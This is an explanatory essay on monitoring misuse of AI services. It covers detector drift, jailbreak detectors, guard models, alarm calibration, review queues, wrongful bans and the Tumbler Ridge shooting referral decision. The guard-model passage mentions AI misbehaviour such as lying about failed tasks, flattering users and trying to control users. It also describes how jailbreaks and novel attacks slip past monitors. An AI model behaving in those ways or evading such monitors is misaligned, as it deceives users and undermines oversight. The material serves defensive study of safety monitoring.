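The confirmed count can be trusted only if the reviewers or labelling model haven't changed either. When an alarm goes off at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sampled posts and have experts check the ones behind the rise. They also keep using the same version of the labelling model where they can.

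A staged release makes this easier. If the company gives the new model to a random tenth of accounts, the two groups start with the same mix of users, and outside events affect both. Running both the old and new text detectors on each group then shows how much of any difference comes from the detector. Staff can also replay stored requests through both models to see whether the new one helps with requests that the old one refused.

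The company can also watch a few labels that the release shouldn't affect. If those jump too, the cause is probably a measurement problem. Drug-safety researchers use a similar idea, and *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines it with MaxSPRT. Such a check would have helped the vaccine network in its early days. Davis reports that an older whooping-cough vaccine at first appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, most likely because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the same years.

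### How detectors go out of date

A detector can also get worse without being modified, because the people it is meant to catch change what they type. Piet, Chow and colleagues measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) for jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

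Retraining the detector every week cut misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the researchers trained it on those labels as if they were correct. They used no human labels after the first month.

That excellent result depends on jailbreaks being common. They made up about 17% of the dataset, so nearly everything the detector labelled as a jailbreak was one. On the hypothetical service, a detector with the same false-positive rate would flag about a thousand harmless conversations for every harmful one. Weekly retraining on those flags would reinforce its mistakes unless reviewers confirmed them first. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it, so its performance could decay faster in practice.

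Self-training works only when attacks change gradually. For entirely new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other questions it should refuse. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. Planted test cases also have to include some new attacks, because a detector may keep catching last year's cases perfectly while getting worse at catching new ones.

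Unfamiliar harm is a bigger problem than gradual change. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models (language models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe) on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. Most of the seven are misbehaviour by the AI, such as lying about a failed task or flattering the user, not misuse by a person. At a 1% false-positive rate, a guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it had trained on, but an average of only 39% across the seven new kinds. Detection rates for the new kinds ranged from 83% for replies that try to control the user to 0% for insecure code.

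The researchers then added *novelty detectors*, which measure how unlike the training data a conversation is. One uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. Another takes the guard model's activations $x$ and computes their Mahalanobis distance from those of safe training conversations, which have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)}$$

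Adding both raised average recall from 39% to about 46%, but recall stayed below 1% on insecure code and on one kind of deception. A small guard model with a novelty detector did at least as well as a guard model 20 times its size without one.

Novelty detectors also flag harmless things that are new. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98% with the Mahalanobis detector added. If the hypothetical service gained 100,000 Swahili conversations a day, its flags would nearly double overnight because of a change in users. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the novelty detector's training data cut the share flagged to 7.6%, with no loss of recall.

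That repair is easy, but someone has to notice the problem and confirm that the conversations are harmless. A novelty score therefore seems more useful for choosing which conversations reviewers sample than for raising flags directly.

### False alarms within a conversation

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm within a single conversation. If a detector checks each message with a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has a 39% chance of at least one flag.

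Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple remedy, which is to set the threshold on whole conversations. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a threshold $\lambda$. They take $n$ safe conversations, find the share $\hat R(\lambda)$ that would ever have triggered an alarm, and choose the highest threshold for which

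$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

The chance of a false alarm at any point in a new safe conversation is then at most $\varepsilon$, averaged over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps this chance below $\varepsilon$ for nearly every calibration set, but it catches fewer dangerous conversations.

The researchers compared this with sequential tests that track how many times more probable the scores so far are in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one. In theory, that ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a safe conversation, however long it runs, so raising an alarm at 20 should keep the risk of a false alarm to 5% or less. In practice, the ratio has to be estimated, and in one experiment on maths problems a sequential test exceeded its false-alarm limit.

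The single threshold was competitive with the sequential tests and raised its alarms earlier. On the maths problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the sequential tests caught more of them but much later. The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. Monitors using a classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset, but those using a general-purpose classifier caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

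A stricter limit needs more calibration data. Even if no calibration conversation triggers an alarm, the formula requires $1/(n+1) \le \varepsilon$, so a limit of 0.1% takes at least 999 safe conversations and a limit of one in a million takes at least 999,999. This is feasible because harmless conversations are plentiful. But people would have to read the most suspicious conversations in the calibration set, because a single harmful one among the million could push the threshold too low to catch others like it.

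*Conf-Guard* (2026) applies the same kind of calibration to misses. It calibrates on conversations in which attackers tried to jailbreak a model, to limit the share of future attacks that succeed before the system ends the conversation. Both guarantees assume that future conversations resemble the calibration set, as if they had all been shuffled together. New users can break that assumption for false alarms, as the Swahili test suggests, and new attacks can break it for misses. After a release, the company can recalibrate its false-alarm limit within days using fresh harmless traffic, but it may wait months for enough confirmed attacks to recalibrate its limit on misses.

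## Human review and action on flagged cases

A detector that flags 0.05% of the hypothetical service's conversations produces 50,000 flags a day. At five minutes each, reading one day's flags would take 4,167 hours. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day, five days a week, can read 360 flags a week, so the company would need nearly 1,000 reviewers for this one detector.

### Shrinking the queue

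Suppose the 50,000 flags come from 20,000 accounts, including all 50 accounts that had harmful conversations that day. Reviewers can read all of an account's flags together in about eight minutes. A language model first reads the same material and keeps 90% of the harmful accounts and 5% of the harmless ones. The company then ranks the remaining accounts, and reviewers read the top 500.

| Queue | Size | Harmful accounts in it | Reviewer-hours a day |
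|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag separately | 50,000 flags | 50 | 4,167 |
| Grouped by account | 20,000 accounts | 50 | 2,667 |
| After the language model's check | 1,040 accounts | 45 | 139 |
| Top of the ranking | 500 accounts | 40 | 67 |

The work falls by 98%, and about one account in twelve is now harmful. But ten harmful accounts never reach a person.

Grouping flags by account loses the least information, but it can hide a serious flag among trivial ones. If an account has 200 flags for violent fiction and one for a threat against a real neighbour, a reviewer who reads only the first ten will probably miss the threat. The queue should therefore rank each account by its most serious flag and show reviewers that flag first.

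The harmful accounts that the language model drops are harder to notice. It drops five of them along with nearly 19,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer who rechecked 50 dropped accounts a day would find a harmful one about every eleven weeks. Planting known harmful cases would reveal a weak triage model much sooner.

How much harm reviewers can prevent depends on how the company ranks flagged accounts. Ranking by probability alone would fill the reviewers' day with petty scams. For example, an account with a 30% chance of running a petty scam would rank above one with a 2% chance of seeking help with a pathogen. But if stopping the scam averts a loss of $5,000 and stopping the pathogen work averts $500,000, the expected savings are $1,500 and $10,000, so the second account should come first.

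If 1,040 accounts are flagged each day and reviewers get through 500, the backlog will grow by 540 a day, to about 16,000 after a month. Most of those accounts would by then be too old to matter. It seems better to put the leftover accounts under closer automated monitoring and return them to the queue if new evidence appears.

How long a flagged case can wait for review depends on the harm. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a review the next morning could still stop the project. An attack on a computer network may be over by then. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for review. This limits the damage from a slow queue but also interrupts people whose harmless work keeps triggering the detector.

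### Tax audits and the division of reviewers' time

Reviewers who read only the top of the queue will never find the dangerous cases that the ranking places too low. Tax authorities have the same problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax due, and its examiners concentrate on returns that look suspicious. For research, it also audits thousands of returns chosen at random within groups such as income bands. Most of these audits recover little money for the effort, but they let the agency estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall and provide data for updating the scores. If the agency trained its scoring formula only on returns that already looked suspicious, the training data would not include evasion in returns that look safe.

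Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested a method for using one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate its total. The method predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find, sorts the returns into bins by that prediction, and samples more heavily from the higher bins. On real data from the research audits, it found about as much unpaid tax as methods designed only for that purpose, and it also gave an unbiased estimate of the total. According to the paper, the IRS was incorporating results of this research into its audit selection.

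The same idea could work on the reviewers' queue. Suppose the 300 highest-ranked accounts contain 36 of the 45 harmful ones, and the other 740 contain 9. Reviewers could read all 300 and a random 200 of the rest. They would find about 38 harmful accounts a day, compared with 40 if they read strictly from the top. After a month, the random sample would let them estimate how many harmful accounts the lower part of the queue contains, to within about 20%.

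This method can't replace random checks of unflagged traffic. Harm is far rarer there than errors are in tax returns or harmful accounts are in the shortened queue.

If the team has 100 hours a day, it might reasonably give 67 to the queue, 20 to random conversations that no detector flagged, and 13 to new patterns. The random checks would cover about 7,200 conversations a month, enough to notice a harm that affects one conversation in 2,400. The 13 hours for new patterns would cover about a dozen leads from clusters or disproportionality statistics, at an hour each. These numbers are only a starting point, and new patterns deserve more time after a product launch. The company should protect the time for random checks and new patterns, because on any given day an urgent case will seem more important than reading an ordinary conversation.

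Tax audits also show how an agency's goal affects who gets investigated. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it didn't know anyone's race. They simulated other ways to choose audits among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. Trying to minimize audits that ended with no change to the return tended to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers, but they were not audited at a higher rate than others when the goal was to find the most unpaid tax. An AI company that judges its reviewers by the share of cases in their queue that are real violations could also end up concentrating on small, easily proved violations by one group of users. It should compare review and ban rates across languages and countries.

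### How rarity affects reviewers

Reviewers also make more mistakes when harm is rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that most of this effect arose because volunteers became more willing to answer "no", although they could still tell targets from other objects. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses in simple laboratory tasks are hasty button presses.

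Haste is unlikely to explain the results in hospitals, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. They missed 12% when they later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect on radiologists' overall accuracy when prevalence varied from 2% to 28%. The results are compatible because the measure of accuracy in Gur's study doesn't change when readers merely become more reluctant to answer "yes".

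Airports project fake weapons onto X-ray images, a practice called *threat image projection*, partly to keep screeners alert. The computer tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Rare tests may not be enough to keep screeners alert. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. When threats were rare, they also did better after a block of bags in which threats were common and they received feedback on every answer.

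Projected images test only how well a person reads the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those failures could have happened at any step, including the body scan or the pat-down.

A reviewer has minutes to read a transcript and can reread it, unlike someone glancing at an X-ray, but still has to search through a long agent session. There is some evidence that people also miss targets in text more often when they are rare. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) gave volunteers 300 emails to process in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

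Rarity can also produce the opposite error. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began rejecting ambiguous ones that they would previously have accepted. A 2021 study co-authored by Levari and Wolfe found that people sorting coloured dots missed more of the rare targets when they got feedback, and saw targets that weren't there when they didn't. People who review flagged AI use rarely learn whether they were right, so they may be at more risk of gradually widening their idea of harm and banning innocent people.

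If the 2005 figures applied to transcripts, they would strongly support a short queue. Reviewers who read all 20,000 accounts, where only one in 400 is harmful, would miss at least 30% of the 50 harmful accounts and find about 35. Reviewers who read only the top 500, which include 40 of the harmful accounts, would miss about 16% of those and find about 34, with a fortieth of the work. The exact numbers are not reliable, but tired reviewers reading every account would also miss some of the ten harmful accounts that triage leaves out.

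When a company plants cases to test its reviewers, it should include harmless look-alikes as well as real harm, because otherwise reviewers could score well by judging everything harmful. A few practice cases with immediate feedback at the start of a shift might also help, as they did for the airport screeners. For serious cases, two people should decide separately, and neither should see the language model's classification until they have recorded their own decision.

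### Matching the response to the evidence

A flag can justify a temporary step before anyone has confirmed wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that can stop an AI agent when it flags the agent's actions, and the developer then checks whether anything was wrong. Companies can treat human misuse similarly, taking quick, reversible steps on weak evidence and lasting ones only after a person has read the case.

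Let $K$ be the harm that a response does to an innocent user, and $B$ the extra loss it averts if the user is guilty, compared with the next milder response. If $p$ is the probability of guilt, the response is worthwhile when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)K$, which means

$$p>\frac{K}{K+B}$$

Suppose a permanent ban would cost an innocent small business $20,000, and banning a petty fraudster would prevent $5,000 more harm than a temporary suspension. The company should then be at least 80% sure that a user is guilty before banning them. If a day's suspension would cost an innocent user $50 and prevent $500 of harm by a guilty one, being about 9% sure is enough.

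For the most serious harms, this formula justifies harsh treatment. If a day's suspension averted an average of $50,000 in harm, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the company could suspend all 20,000 flagged accounts every day. The same toxicologists and security engineers would lose access repeatedly, so $K$ would be much more than $50 for them. A minimum standard of evidence protects these people in a way that a separate calculation for each flag doesn't.

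The table suggests such standards, using the grades of certainty (possible, probable and confirmed) from the earlier definition of harm.

| Response | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | One flag |
| Refusing a request | A detector's verdict on that request |
| Identity or authorisation check | Several flags, or one for grave harm that a second detector supports |
| Temporary suspension | A reviewer's finding of probable harm, or an urgent case that a person will review within hours |
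| Permanent ban | A confirmed violation, read in context, with a right of appeal |
| Referral to police | A trained assessor's judgement that someone may be in serious danger |

A ban depends on what the user has already done on the service, whereas a referral depends on what the user may do to other people. Someone can break the rules flagrantly without endangering anyone, and a dangerous person may never write anything that clearly justifies a ban. A company that refers users only after a ban, and only on stronger evidence, will probably refer too few dangerous people.

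OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with most of these steps. Trained staff read each flagged case with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal bans.

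### Wrongful bans and appeals

Some companies now let software decide both the ban and the appeal. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of Facebook and Instagram. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later she received an automated reply rejecting the appeal and ruling out any further appeal.

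Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then disabled them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until the *Times* intervened. Her case shows why it matters whether a response targets an account or its owner. If hackers were misusing the accounts, Meta was right to stop the activity, but it could have done so by suspending the accounts and then checking identity, without labeling Rodney a child abuser.

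In March, Meta announced that it would give AI more power over both bans and appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review. Meta says that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about. The new tools may well be better on average, but we can't tell from the 13% figure how many mistakes remain, and automated appeals can't correct much if they repeat the mistakes of the original decision.

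Among AI providers, Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

In the later period, 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and Anthropic overturned about 0.12% of all bans. Neither figure measures the share of bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed. Many may have been running throwaway accounts, but some innocent people surely gave up or opened a new account. If 3.3% of the bans that weren't appealed were also wrong, the total would be about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans, compared with the 1,700 that Anthropic overturned. The total could be higher if Anthropic rejected valid appeals.

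A random audit would better estimate how many bans are wrong. If new reviewers re-examined 1,000 random bans without seeing the original verdict and judged 10 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The company could then compare the error rates of automated and human bans, and look for languages or professions with unusually many errors.

An appeal should go to someone who wasn't involved in the ban and can consider new evidence, such as a contract that authorises a security test. The user also needs to know roughly what the accusation is, even if the company keeps its detection methods secret. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gives users of covered services an internal complaint procedure and access to out-of-court dispute settlement, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains.

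### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious known failure after a correct flag involved a user whom OpenAI had already banned. On 10 February 2026, according to DW, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the authorities identified her as Jesse Van Rootselaar and that about two dozen other people were injured.

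OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. An automated system found it and human reviewers then examined it, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

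About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that staff responsible for public relations, including the global affairs chief Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team. But OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

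In either version of events, the detector worked in June. A better classifier would not have changed the outcome at that point, because people had already read the conversations and recognised a violation. The failures were in the decision about the police and in the system for recognising a banned user who came back. The ban may also have made the danger harder to see, because OpenAI could no longer observe the account it knew about and had not linked the second account to it.

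OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police. The company has also changed its criteria to account for users who never state the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. It promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it found the account today.

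O'Leary wrote the letter sixteen days after the attack, when some of those changes were several months old. If the looser criteria were in force before the shooting, reviewing earlier bans again might have led to a referral in time. Any company that changes its referral criteria should apply the new ones to recent cases, starting with those on which its reviewers disagreed.

Canada's federal government responded in June 2026 by introducing Bill C-34, which would require chatbot operators to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour and take emergency measures in a crisis. The maximum fine would be 5% of global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to a summary by the law firm Torys (*Bill C-34*, 2026). The bill had only reached first reading when the summary was written, and it leaves many details to later regulations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September (Weichel,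 *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

Outsiders have struggled to get the records needed to judge what happened. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over some of its documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). It has also lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

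### Whether to refer more cases to the police

The argument for referring more cases to the police is that a company sees only part of the danger. The police may know about earlier threats, access to guns or worried relatives, and unlike a company, they can visit the person. A ban doesn't change the person's intentions. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that companies should have to report violent threats because the only people now looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them.

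The first objection to reporting more flagged conversations to police is that many people write about violence without meaning it. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that a duty to monitor and report private conversations would raise serious concerns about privacy and Canada's Charter of Rights, and that regulators should look at how companies design chatbots. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, the law firm that represents the victims, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. People who fear a police visit may also stop telling anyone about violent thoughts,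 including a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that, in a year, reviewers on the hypothetical service find 20,000 accounts with worrying talk of violence, and 20 of those people will go on to attack someone. Referring them all would report 999 harmless people to police for every attacker. A stricter rule might select 1,000 accounts that include 10 of the attackers, or 99 harmless people for each attacker, but it would leave the other 10 attackers unreported. Which rule is better depends largely on what the police do next. Quietly checking the records of 1,000 people may be justified if it prevents one attack, but sending armed police to visit them all would probably get someone injured.

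OpenAI sent 126,597 child-abuse reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. This system is an imperfect model for referrals about violence, because child-abuse reports mostly concern material that is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a referral about violence is usually a prediction about a person. A clearing house staffed by threat assessors could still help by checking police records first and sending officers only when the combined evidence justified it.

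A new legal duty might change less than its supporters hope. Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that a legal standard would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it had, and that legislators would have to draft it narrowly to protect privacy. The effect would still depend on the wording, since a law that required proof of an imminent attack could have excused the June 2025 decision, while one that covered credible threats without a known date might not have.

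The argument for referring more people to police seems strongest when trained reviewers have read the conversations and believe someone is in danger, as some of OpenAI's staff reportedly did. There are few such cases, and when a reviewer disagrees with management, an outside expert should look at the case before anyone closes it. The argument is weak for automated flags, because nearly all of them are false. Companies should also publish how many people they refer, and ask police what happened afterwards. Without those outcomes, they can't tell whether their threshold for referral is too high or too low.
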